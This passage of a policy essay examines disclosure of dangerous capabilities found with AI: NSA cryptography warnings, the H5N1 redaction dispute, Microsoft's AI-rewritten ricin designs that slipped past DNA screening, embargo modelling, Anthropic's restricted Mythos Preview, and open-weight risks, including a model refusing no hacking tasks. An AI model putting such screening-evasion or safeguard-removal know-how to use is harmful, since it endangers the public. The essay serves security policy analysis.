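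If the guess is right, attackers could learn from the guidance roughly where to look. A developer elsewhere could direct its own model at 256-bit curves, knowing there was something to find. In October, Chainguard had used AI to find a secret flaw in one evening, with only a hint about PHP. A new result in number theory is presumably much harder to find than a bug, but the hint would still save an attacker from spending months on the wrong algorithm.

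Bitcoin's price fell because its owners authorise payments with signatures based on a 256-bit elliptic curve. By 3 December it was at a two-year low, according to *Prince* (Constantin, 2026). Shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a CoinDesk report that, within hours of the warning, 50 bitcoins were moved to newer address formats from each of four wallets untouched since bitcoin's first year. This may have been a sensible precaution, because the oldest format reveals the public key that an attacker would start from, while most newer ones hide it until the owner spends the money.

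*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the government and the companies coordinated their statements of 5 December to avoid a repeat of this confusion. An official assured people that nobody was draining bank accounts and that they did not need to hoard food.

Keeping the algorithm secret probably did less harm than it would in an ordinary disclosure, because organisations need to move to the same post-quantum standards whichever old algorithm is weak. But they still have to decide what to move first. A company that uses RSA in one system and P-256 in another has to rely on Valsorda's reading of a list to judge which is in more danger. Soghoian worries about a rushed upgrade, without the years of planning and testing that went into fixing software that stored years as two digits before 2000. A careless migration could itself take down important systems.

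### The NSA's conflict of interest

Anthropic and OpenAI avoided Intel's mistake with Spectre, which was telling the US government too late. But they told the NSA, which could exploit the weaknesses as well as help get them fixed.

Soghoian, an independent security expert, asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. The NSA claims to be the country's largest employer of mathematicians, and the documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 contained very little about how well it breaks codes. If it found the weaknesses earlier and kept them for spying, the world lost years it could have used to migrate calmly. Only people with access to classified information can say whether that happened.

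The NSA's behaviour since the reports is mildly reassuring. VandeHei reports that the agency issued its warning sooner than even the companies expected, and the warning will lead some of the NSA's own targets to adopt stronger cryptography. However, once outside companies had found the weaknesses, the NSA had less to gain from keeping quiet, because rivals might find them too. The warning is therefore weak evidence of what the agency knew before. The NSA can also still use any weakness against foreign messages it has already collected.

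The US government has a procedure for this kind of conflict, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. When an agency learns of a flaw that the public doesn't know about, officials from several agencies decide whether to disclose it by weighing its value for intelligence and law enforcement against the danger of leaving people exposed. Soghoian thinks the process is biased towards secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography.

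Outsiders also have trouble checking what the NSA does with ordinary flaws. In 2014 researchers revealed Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory. Bloomberg reported, citing two anonymous sources, that the NSA had known of Heartbleed for at least two years and used it. The NSA denied this, and the public had no way to verify either account.

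The process would not have governed what the NSA did with the companies' reports if Soghoian is right about its scope. Anthropic and OpenAI have not said whether they asked for written limits on how the agency could use the details. Soghoian wants people from outside the intelligence agencies to help decide whether to keep such weaknesses secret. That seems right, since an agency can't be expected to judge its own conflict of interest fairly.

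### The request to pause research

The Trump administration also asked the companies to stop looking for more weaknesses. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them complied. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One of the sources said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and both said Google's nearly stopped in November. Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a pause in their joint statement.

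The same report, from 7 December, describes stricter rules that the NSA is considering. Staff at AI companies would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the NSA would see significant findings first, and companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses. It is unclear whether these would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. They would be the strictest US limits on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control the use and export of strong encryption.

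The case for a pause is serious. Replacing old algorithms takes years, and an AI model might find new attacks on them in weeks. Each new attack is another secret to guard, and VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to make these decisions, including "who sees what when".

The cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI cited this argument approvingly in their statement, and added that people come to trust cryptography because it survives repeated attempts to break it. Soghoian told Reuters that nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math". One of the anonymous sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, and that some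 estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The comparison is rough, because a general lead in AI may not be a lead in cryptography, but a long pause could use up much of the advantage defenders gained from early discovery.

Security clearances would also be a problem because many cryptographers at American companies are foreign. If the government classified their research, some could lose the right to read their own work. The companies would have to seek exemptions or leave the research to Americans.

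A narrower pause would make more sense. Defenders would learn from further attacks on RSA or elliptic curves how much time they have left, but the remedy would stay the same. Research on ML-KEM and ML-DSA is much more valuable because governments are telling everyone to adopt them. If they have a serious flaw, finding it in 2027 would be far better than finding it after the whole internet has switched. That makes the lattice papers useful, even though they left Anthropic somewhat less confident in the long-term security of the two standards. Valsorda finds the papers reassuring because they suggest that AI companies are attacking the new standards and have found nothing worse.

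### Consulting officials on timing

The companies say they consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". This is sensible in principle, because officials may know whether a foreign government has already found a weakness and which military or financial systems depend on the algorithm. They can also brief companies such as Cloudflare, which can protect many customers at once.

But consultation can turn into a veto on publication. Soghoian's understanding is that the experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to the most important event of their careers if they speak. As a result, academic cryptographers have been largely silent about the findings. A developer in this position should agree in advance on a date by which it may publish a basic notice, even if it never publishes the method. The notice could confirm that the weakness is real, estimate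 roughly how soon it might matter and explain what people should do.

Which agency issues the guidance also matters. The NSA wrote its guidance mainly for classified and military networks, so banks and hospitals had to guess how much of it applied to them. They normally look to NIST, which sets the civilian standards and, unlike the NSA, does not break codes. If the companies report another weakness of this kind, they should ask for NIST to be involved from the start and to publish advice for everyone else on the same day as the NSA.

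## The H5N1 papers and withholding in biology

Anthropic and OpenAI announced their cryptographic discoveries but kept the methods secret. In December 2011 the US government asked two scientific journals to do something similar with studies of H5N1 bird flu, by printing the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. Its advisers changed their minds within four months, and both journals printed the studies in full. Microsoft researchers later had more success keeping a project on AI-designed proteins private until DNA suppliers had improved their checks.

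### Two studies of bird flu

H5N1 mainly infects birds. It has killed about half of the people known to have caught it. It does not spread easily from person to person, and in 2011 nobody knew whether it could evolve to do so. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin each altered the virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded both studies. The results gave governments a reason to prepare for an H5N1 pandemic, but the papers also explained how to make the altered viruses.

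According to Avian Flu Diary, Fouchier announced his result at a conference in September 2011. That autumn the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of independent experts that advises the US government, reviewed both papers. It recommended that the journals, *Science* and *Nature*, publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone copy the work. The government agreed and passed the request on to the journals. CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011) called the request unprecedented. The journals could have refused, because biology has no equivalent of the "born secret" rule for nuclear weapons.

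Some scientists objected to withholding at once. Zimmer's *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill* quotes the virologist Vincent Racaniello as saying that the point of a scientific paper is to let others duplicate the findings.

### The search for a way to share the details

The government said it was working on a way to give the full details to scientists with a good reason to see them. A laboratory in Vietnam that monitors poultry, for example, might want to know which mutations to look for. Someone would have to decide whether that laboratory qualified, send it the details securely and stop it from passing them on, and no organisation was set up to do this.

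In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 experts to Geneva, including Fouchier, Kawaoka and representatives of the NIH institute that had funded them. The journals' editors also took part. CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reports that the experts unanimously judged it impossible to set up a system for redacting the papers quickly. They preferred to publish everything after a delay, to give scientists time to explain the work to the public and review its safety. Paul Keim, the NSABB's chair, and Anthony Fauci, who led the NIH institute, did not support full publication.

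Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, told CIDRAP that the group had reasons to lean towards openness. Many of its members were scientists, and the WHO wanted to protect a fragile agreement under which countries share virus samples. Sandman also argued that society should decide how much risk to accept, not experts with a stake in the answer. That is a fair criticism of the meeting, but the experts were right about the practical problem with restricted sharing, since six weeks later the NSABB was still asking the government to create a system for it.

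### Why the board changed its advice

Fouchier had brought new data to Geneva. Ferrets already exposed to seasonal flu were fully protected against severe disease from his altered virus, MDedge reports, and he thought most people would have similar protection. Fauci then asked the board to look at the papers again.

The board met on 29 and 30 March, read revised versions of both papers, questioned the authors and heard a classified security briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. The board voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific corrections.

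The majority thought the revised papers would not help anyone do harm in the near term, because the mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. They also worried that other countries would stop cooperating if the United States appeared to be hiding information that could protect public health.

The six dissenters thought Fouchier's data suggested that his altered virus was as dangerous as the original, so the paper would directly help someone misuse it. They were less worried about Kawaoka's paper, which used less virulent strains.

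The majority still said Fouchier's paper should leave out any further information that would let someone build a virus with both properties. Both sides also wanted a secure way to share sensitive results with people who needed them. The majority expected more such results "in the very near future".

Dutch officials said Fouchier still needed a licence to send his paper to *Science*, an American journal, because doing so would export sensitive technology under EU rules. Fouchier argued that the rules exempt basic scientific research, but he applied under protest and received a licence in late April 2012. *Nature* published Kawaoka's study in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. A Dutch court backed the government in 2013, but an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without settling whether such papers need a licence.

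### Why redaction failed

The board saw the papers too late. Fouchier had already told a conference that the experiment worked, and the board noted that both teams had used well-known techniques. Skilled virologists therefore knew it could be done and had a fair idea how. Removing the exact mutations might still have slowed them down, but the board concluded that researchers and funders should deal with such risks early in a project, well before there is a manuscript.

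The law also made partial secrecy harder than full publication. US export rules generally exempt research that is open to everyone, but not details that go only to selected people. *Nature* could print a complete paper without a US export licence, while an American scientist who emailed the missing pages to the laboratory in Vietnam might have needed one. Dutch officials, by contrast, wanted Fouchier to get a licence before publishing at all. Because the papers were not classified, a US agency that kept the full versions would also have needed another legal ground to refuse freedom-of-information requests for them.

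### Whether publication helped surveillance

The best argument for publishing the details was that they could help health officials monitor the virus. A laboratory that knows which mutations matter can check for them when it sequences a sample from a chicken or a pig. If it finds some of them, officials can treat that strain as a higher risk and choose vaccines accordingly. The NSABB majority said that new evidence on how the virus was evolving in nature had strengthened this argument, but that more research was needed.

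The six dissenters replied that H5N1 might evolve differently outside the laboratory, so officials who concentrated on Fouchier's mutations could miss more important ones. The dissenters also doubted that the surveillance system at the time could spot a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

The dissenters were probably right about the short term, since a list of mutations does little to help a country that sequences few samples or gets the results weeks late. The finding that H5N1 could adapt to mammals at all was more valuable, and the board's original plan would have published it. Sandman complained that the dispute over publication distracted people from this warning.

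### From reviewing papers to banning experiments

Flu researchers had voluntarily paused this kind of work in January 2012. The pause lasted a year, until 40 leading researchers declared it over, according to CIDRAP's *NIH panel supports stronger safeguards for H5N1 research*. The US government began to review risky projects before they produced a paper. It adopted its first such policy in March 2012, stopped funding some experiments on flu and related threats in October 2014, and lifted the funding pause in December 2017, when it introduced a new review system.

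The current rules are much stricter. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, if the consequences for society could be serious. Two of the seven are making an agent more transmissible and changing which species it can infect, so the ban would probably cover the ferret experiments. The American Society for Microbiology says the broad definitions will make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules fear the wording is too vague.

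The policy also requires the lead scientist to stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours if federally funded research unexpectedly turns out to fall under the ban. A scientist or institution that fails to recognise and report such research can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. AI developers have no comparable duty to notify under US law.

Purely computational research is mostly outside the ban, even if it designs new biological agents. The policy applies once a scientist proposes to make one.

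### The Paraphrase Project

Making a designed protein usually requires DNA, which most laboratories order from specialist suppliers. Many suppliers screen orders with software that looks for similarities to known toxins and pathogens, so it can miss a toxin that someone has rewritten to look unfamiliar but still function. In October 2023 two Microsoft scientists, Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz, used freely available AI tools to design thousands of rewritten versions of the poison ricin on a computer. They asked two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, to run the designs through their screening software, which missed them.

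The scientists told the heads of both companies and a few trusted contacts, including biosecurity officials at the White House science office. They then formed a small group to work on a fix. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes how Jacob Beal, who works on screening software at RTX BBN Technologies, asked whom they could safely tell. The group decided it could include anyone able to reproduce the work within a few hours, since secrecy would do little to stop them.

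In a Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann says the major screening systems had a patch within a week or two. That patch dealt with ricin, so the team tested the software on rewritten versions of 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and 10 from viruses. In July 2024, after about ten months of confidential work, the team gave details of the flaw and the fix to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with more than 40 members. A public draft followed in December 2024. The final paper appeared in *Science* in October 2025, and *The Paraphrase Project* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) summarises it.

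Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues report in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* that the updated tools caught an average of 97 percent of the rewritten proteins judged most likely to work. That is a large improvement, but about 3 percent still got through. The team used computer predictions to judge which proteins would work, so the figure might be different for proteins that really are toxic.

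Some orders may also never reach the updated tools, because most screening is still voluntary and standards vary between suppliers, according to Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026). A Senate bill, S. 3741, would make screening mandatory in the United States. The tools will need further updates too. Tessa Alexanian of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit that worked on the project, expects future AI tools to design proteins that look much less like anything in nature. James Diggans of Twist would like someone to repeat the study every six months.

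### Releasing the data in tiers

Deciding what to publish took much longer than fixing the software. Wittmann says the decision took a year and a half to nearly two years. Some experts wanted the team to release everything so that people could build better defences, while others wanted it to release very little. When the team submitted a paper without the most sensitive details, the reviewers for *Science* asked for them.

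The solution was to publish the paper and let IBBIS control access to the rest. Alexanian describes three tiers of restricted material, from least to most useful to an attacker:

1. the rewritten protein sequences;
2. the sequences together with a record of which ones the screening software caught;
3. the code that produces and tests them.

Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. Rejected applicants are told why and can reply. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* adds that IBBIS can release material publicly once the risk has fallen, and that Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the system running.

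This system is close to what the NSABB asked for in 2012. It came too late for the H5N1 papers. The Paraphrase team had an easier task because it had found the problem itself, told few people and kept control of the data until the system was ready. The system's main weakness is that IBBIS can't take the data back if an approved researcher leaks them.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

An evaluator could divide a capability finding in much the same way. If a model gave novices useful help with a pathogen, the evaluator could publish the general conclusion, share the test with other developers, and show the model's answers only to a few specialists. The H5N1 case suggests that the evaluator should arrange all this, including any export licences, before running the test.

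The AI design tools stayed freely available, so the Paraphrase team relied on a defence outside the tools. This is also an option for dangerous AI models. It worked for the Paraphrase team because a few dozen companies handle many of the orders and had a reason to cooperate.

The comparison no longer holds once the public can use the model. The NSABB could read two manuscripts and decide which pages to remove, but nobody can read in advance every answer a model might give. A user can ask it new questions, describe a failed experiment and ask what to try next, and might even get suggestions for the steps missing from a redacted paper. Keeping the evaluator's report secret would then protect very little, because the model itself is the dangerous material. A developer that has not yet released the model can still approve users one by one, as IBBIS does for its top tier.

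Another difference, Alexanian points out, is that a biological design can't hurt anyone until someone makes it, so DNA suppliers can catch some dangerous designs after a model has produced them. Hacking has no checkpoint this clear, because an AI agent that writes a working attack can also launch it.

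## How long to stay silent and when to tell the public

When no patch is coming to end an embargo, how long to stay silent should depend on how soon attackers would find out anyway and how much sooner defences would be ready if the public knew.

### What an announcement gives to each side

The main argument for silence is that even a vague announcement helps attackers. A criminal group or foreign agency deciding whether to spend a year on a problem learns that the year would probably not be wasted, and may also learn where to start. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study of secret software flaws, reports that a hint about a bug in a particular piece of code is enough for experienced exploit developers to find it. Once one flaw becomes public, other people search the same code for more. An alarming announcement can also cause confusion, as the cryptography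 warnings of December 2026 did.

The main argument for telling the public is that a developer can privately brief 50 companies but not every hospital and water company. Once the developer's claim of danger is public, outside experts may also find that it is exaggerated or that the developer has missed something worse. Publicity also makes it harder for a developer to release the model anyway, or for officials to set a warning aside, as CISA did with the recommendations in its SS7 report.

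A developer can avoid much of this conflict by announcing the capability while withholding the method, but this works less well when the announcement is specific. Attackers learn little about where to search if the developer says that its model can find flaws in every major operating system, but they may need only a few days to find a flaw if they know it is in one small library. The developer should therefore describe the danger broadly, unless people need to know the specific product to protect themselves. Because outsiders can't check a claim without seeing the evidence, someone independent should review it in private and publish a conclusion.

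### How often two people find the same flaw

Nobody has measured how quickly attackers independently obtain a dangerous AI capability. The closest evidence is about software flaws, and two studies from 2017 had very different results.

Ablon and Bogart obtained records of just over 200 exploits, or working attacks, from a private research group they call BUSBY. The exploits dated from 2002 to 2016 and relied on flaws that were secret when the group found them. Others later made public 0.87 percent of the group's stockpile in a typical 90 days, 5.76 percent in a typical year, and 40 percent over the full 14 years. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average, though a quarter lasted less than about 18 months.

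In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) studied 2,679 mostly serious flaws in four widely used products. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two separate parties had reported it, usually before a patch came out. Overall, 12.7 percent of the flaws were rediscovered. The rate was 10.8 percent for the Chrome browser, 14 percent for Firefox, 21.9 percent for the Android operating system and 3.5 percent for OpenSSL, though the OpenSSL sample contained only 57 flaws.

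The estimates differ most over three months, the length of an ordinary embargo. By then, other people had reported 9.5 percent of the Chrome flaws and 20.2 percent of the Android ones, at least ten times the RAND figure.

Both studies have problems. The security firm Risk Based Security, in an article on Flashpoint's website, complained that nobody could check RAND's result because the data were secret. Herr and colleagues had to correct their paper. The first version, from July 2017, gave a rate of 15 to 20 percent, but some of the duplicates it counted came from Google's automatic testing system or from one person reporting the same bug twice. They also suggested in that version that flaws the NSA kept secret might account for up to a third of the previously unknown flaws attackers used each year, but they dropped this from the October revision.

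Much of the disagreement comes from the two studies measuring different things. BUSBY's researchers were skilled and chose flaws useful in attacks, while many of the people reporting bugs to Google were presumably looking for whatever they could find, often with similar tools. In data that Herr and colleagues got from Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounties, researchers rediscovered 16.9 percent of the most severe flaws but 28.1 percent of those one level down, which supports this explanation.

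Each study also misses some rediscoveries. If a foreign intelligence agency found one of BUSBY's flaws and kept quiet, RAND would have counted the flaw as still secret. Herr and colleagues can't count rediscoveries made after a patch is out, because people then stop reporting the flaw. Two teams found Heartbleed within days of each other, yet OpenSSL's records credit only one. On the other hand, most of the people who filed duplicate reports were not attackers. A range of 6 to 22 percent a year is only a reasonable guess at the rediscovery rate for flaws that people find without AI.

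The choice of rediscovery rate matters a great deal to governments that keep flaws for spying. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that if rediscovery is rare enough, officials acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose anything from the NSA's stockpile. Herr told CyberScoop that, given the higher figures, agencies should keep fewer flaws or examine their reasons for keeping them more strictly.

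### What AI does to these rates

Two people who put similar questions to similar models will often get similar answers. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, an April 2026 discussion on a security mailing list, Lang (2026) reported that several independent groups using AI were sending Red Hat the same flaw while it was still under embargo. Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that perhaps a third of Samba's valid security bugs are now reported more than once. Some maintainers have concluded that an embargo on an AI-found flaw is pointless. However, the company ROI AI (2026) said it had sent about a dozen reports to one large project and nobody had yet called any of them a duplicate.

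Controlled tests also show a lot of overlap. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), seven models produced 110 findings of unpatched flaws in the core of Windows, covering 70 different flaws. For 77 of the 110 findings, at least one other model had examined the faulty function by a similar point in its search.

Inexpensive models can repeat much of this work when given the right files. Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026), in *HoF-Bench*, gave ten inexpensive models the files containing 95 flaws that their company's AI system had discovered. The best model found 65 in four attempts. Flaws in programs written in C, the language of much basic internet software, were harder to find, and a typical model found 14 of 45. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) ran a similar test on six flaws connected with Claude Mythos Preview. Even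 with the right file, GPT-5.5 found only two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none.

So AI has probably raised the rediscovery rate sharply for easy flaws and much less for the hardest ones. The hard ones may stay secret until another developer has a comparable model, and then become easy to find for everyone using it. A constant yearly rate, like those from 2017, would not account for this jump.

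Defences have not sped up to match. A November 2026 survey of AI bug-finding, also titled *SoK*, examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative. The median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. It reached 148 days in the most recent quarter, though that figure covers only 28 cases. The survey also found no noticeable drop in the time from disclosure to attack, despite many maintainers' fears. The case for shorter embargoes therefore rests more on rediscovery than on faster attacks after publication.

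### A simple model of silence

The model below is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. Attackers obtain the finding at a rate of *h* per month, through their own work, theft or hints in an announcement. Defences take *D* months to arrive and then work perfectly. If attackers get the finding first, people are exposed until the defences are ready. The expected number of exposed months is:

*D − (1 − e^(−hD)) / h*

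The part after the minus sign is the average time, within the *D* months, that attackers spend without the finding.

| Choice | *h* | *D* | Expected exposed months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.02 | 24 | 4.9 |
| Announcement, and defenders respond quickly | 0.10 | 9 | 3.1 |
| Announcement, and defenders respond slowly | 0.10 | 18 | 9.7 |
| Private briefing for the most important defenders | 0.03 | 12 | 1.9 |

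At a rate of 0.02 a month, attackers have about a 21 percent chance of getting the finding within a year, which is close to the rediscovery rate for Android. At 0.10, the chance is 70 percent. With these numbers, an announcement reduces exposure only if it cuts the time to a defence from 24 months to less than about 12. The case for an announcement is weak unless the finder can name someone likely to act much faster after it.

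The result is sensitive to the rate under silence. If it matched RAND's 5.76 percent a year, silence would lead to only 1.4 exposed months, fewer than an announcement would even with a quick response. If AI pushed the rate up to 0.05 a month, silence would lead to 10 exposed months, slightly more than an announcement with a slow response.

When no defence will ever arrive, silence can only delay the harm. Attackers would take 50 months on average to get the finding under silence (1/0.02) and 10 months after an announcement (1/0.10), so silence delays them by 40 months on average. After that, people are exposed indefinitely either way. Someone might think of a defence during the delay, but only if the finder has told somebody who could work on one, so complete secrecy can itself be the reason that no defence arrives.

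A private briefing does best in the table because it speeds up the defence without telling many attackers. This works only if a small group can provide most of the protection, as chip designers and operating system makers could for Spectre. For a threat to thousands of separate hospitals, briefing 50 companies might barely change *D*.

The model leaves out a lot. It counts a month in which one intelligence agency has the capability the same as a month in which every criminal has it, although the second would usually be far worse. It treats defences as arriving all at once, but some people protect themselves early and others never do. It also ignores the public's interest in knowing what developers are building, which may justify an announcement even if it does not improve security.

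### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic combined private briefing with a public announcement for Claude Mythos Preview. Its launch partners were already using the model in March 2026, and it told the public on 7 April. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes several flaws that maintainers had already fixed, including the OpenBSD bug and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated tests had run the faulty line of FFmpeg code five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic withheld the model and the details of unpatched flaws.

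Anthropic named the launch partners, including Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, but did not name the more than 40 other organisations with access. It offered them up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

The company had also briefed senior US officials, including some at CISA and CAISI. Defense One's *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws* quotes a company official as saying that involving the government early was "a priority from the start". But later in April, Axios reported that CISA still could not use the model, although the NSA, which breaks into foreign networks, was using it and CAISI was reportedly testing it. The reason is unclear, though CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce and the administration was in a legal fight with Anthropic. Without access, CISA, which power and water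 companies usually ask for advice, knew about the threat only second-hand.

Other parts of the government heard later. According to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month*, Anthropic briefed the chief information officers of federal agencies on 7 and 8 May and members of the House Homeland Security Committee in mid-May. These officials run or oversee systems that needed protection, and they could have used the month before the briefings to work on protecting them.

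The choice of partners also left gaps. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* noted that the first group seemed to include few firms specialising in infrastructure security. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. Chinese and Russian companies were excluded throughout.

Vaibhav Garg and three colleagues at Comcast, writing for Aspen Digital, object to one company making these decisions in private. They argue that no developer knows every industry's systems and that early access gives the chosen companies an advantage over their competitors. They want public rules on who qualifies and what participants must do, but would keep the flaws themselves secret. Comcast has a stake in this, since it was not among the named launch partners. The proposal is still sensible, because publishing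 the criteria would tell attackers almost nothing.

By June the programme's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared large American companies that had the model with Chinese and Russian technology companies that could not get it. The companies with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds from 1.4 percent.

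The share of flaws that were exploited fell largely because more flaws were disclosed, while the number exploited did not change. The extra disclosures evidently gave attackers little new material, which is encouraging, but this is weaker evidence that anyone suffered fewer attacks. Mosk also can't observe whether users installed the patches. The comparison can't show whether the April announcement encouraged attackers, since they could read it wherever their targets were.

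Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* reports that by early May at least one group had gained access to Mythos Preview without permission through one of Anthropic's vendors. Even a private programme therefore raises *h* somewhat.

Still, Anthropic was probably right to announce the capability. It expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, which would put *h* at around 0.1 a month even without an announcement. Announcing could not have raised that rate by much, and any extra time it gave defenders was a gain. The case for announcing would have been much weaker if Anthropic had expected to stay ahead for five years.

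### Whether the warnings are marketing

Readers had good reason to be suspicious of Anthropic's announcement. A company that calls its product too dangerous to release is also telling customers and investors how good the product is. Anthropic planned to charge Glasswing participants for Mythos Preview once their free credits ran out, and it sells another product that scans code for flaws. It also argued in the announcement that the United States and its allies must keep their lead in AI, a policy that would suit an American AI company.

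The best reply to the charge that the announcement was advertising is that other people checked, including UK AISI. Mosk reports that on ExploitBench, a CAISI test of turning flaws into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, compared with 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Anthropic's best public model at the time. Maintainers also confirmed and patched bugs that the model had found, which they would not have done if the bugs weren't real. On the day of the announcement, the independent developer Simon Willison accepted the case for restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

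These checks show that the capability was real, but not how much of it came from the model. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* argues that the public evidence can't yet separate the model's ability from the effects of the software around it and the amount of searching Anthropic paid for. If the software and a large search budget accounted for much of the result, attackers might get similar results from models they already have, and defenders would have less time than the announcement implied.

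A developer's warning can be true even if it is also good publicity. Developers could make their warnings more credible by letting a government institute publish its results on the same day, saying what defenders should do in response, and keeping restrictions in place until a condition stated in advance is met. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos Preview to everyone. It released Fable 5 a week later, according to the unofficial site mythos.one. Outsiders had no published standard for judging whether the safeguards were ready.

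### What could replace the patch date

If there is no patch to wait for, the finder, the developer and any government agency involved can agree at the start on other events that would end the silence. They should also decide whether, after each event, they would publish only a short notice that the capability exists or the method as well.

A fixed date is the easiest option to write into a contract, because nobody has to judge whether the date has arrived. It also limits how long an embarrassed developer can delay. The choice of date matters because, with *h* at 0.02, attackers would have an 11 percent chance of getting the finding within six months and a 38 percent chance within two years. Since defences may not be ready by the fixed date, only the short notice should be released then.

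A defensive milestone makes more sense for disclosing the method. The parties could wait, for example, until a given share of DNA suppliers block a set of test orders, or until most banks have replaced a weak algorithm. Anthropic does something like this for individual bugs, promising to reveal the details behind its hashes once a fix is in place. But a milestone is a poor trigger for the first notice, because people who have heard nothing will be slow to protect themselves, and the milestone might never arrive.

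Silence also loses most of its value once a rival's model has the same capability. CAISI or UK AISI could check for this by running the original test on each new model they receive. They should give notice before the rival releases its model, because after that defenders would have no time left to prepare. The notice is urgent if anyone will be able to download the new model.

The parties should respond quickly to a leak, since attackers may already have information that defenders lack. They should have an approved notice ready from the first week so that they can publish it within hours. They need not respond to every rumour, but they should respond if a leak would help a competent attacker narrow the search, or if someone has stolen the model or accessed it without permission.

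Evidence that attackers are using the capability is the strongest reason to tell the public, and software disclosure policies already shorten their deadlines in that case. But such evidence may be hard to recognise. A break-in that relied on an AI model can look like any other, and during the PHP embargo the people involved could not agree on whether they were seeing attacks or only probing. Intelligence agencies may have better evidence than the developer but be unwilling to share it. An agency that joins the agreement should at least promise to confirm that attackers are using the capability, even if it can't explain how it knows.

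The short notice should go out on the fixed date, or earlier if a rival succeeds, a leak occurs or evidence of use appears. Someone other than the developer should settle any dispute over whether one of these events has happened, because the developer may have a product launch that depends on the answer.

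## Dangerous capabilities in open-weight models

A developer that keeps a dangerous model on its own servers can add safeguards, cut off a user or withdraw the model. It gives up these options when it publishes the model's weights, the files that hold the trained parameters, because anyone can then copy the model and run it elsewhere. A warning before the weights are published can still change what the developer releases, while a later one can only help defenders prepare.

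### Why a release is permanent

Constantin (2026) notes in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that nobody can recall an open model, because taking down the original download doesn't remove the copies people have already made. The developer can publish a safer version, but attackers will keep the old one.

Attackers can also train the safeguards away, though sometimes they don't need to. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, refused none of the hacking and biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Developers can't see what people do with private copies. The Decoder reports that UK AISI warns of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

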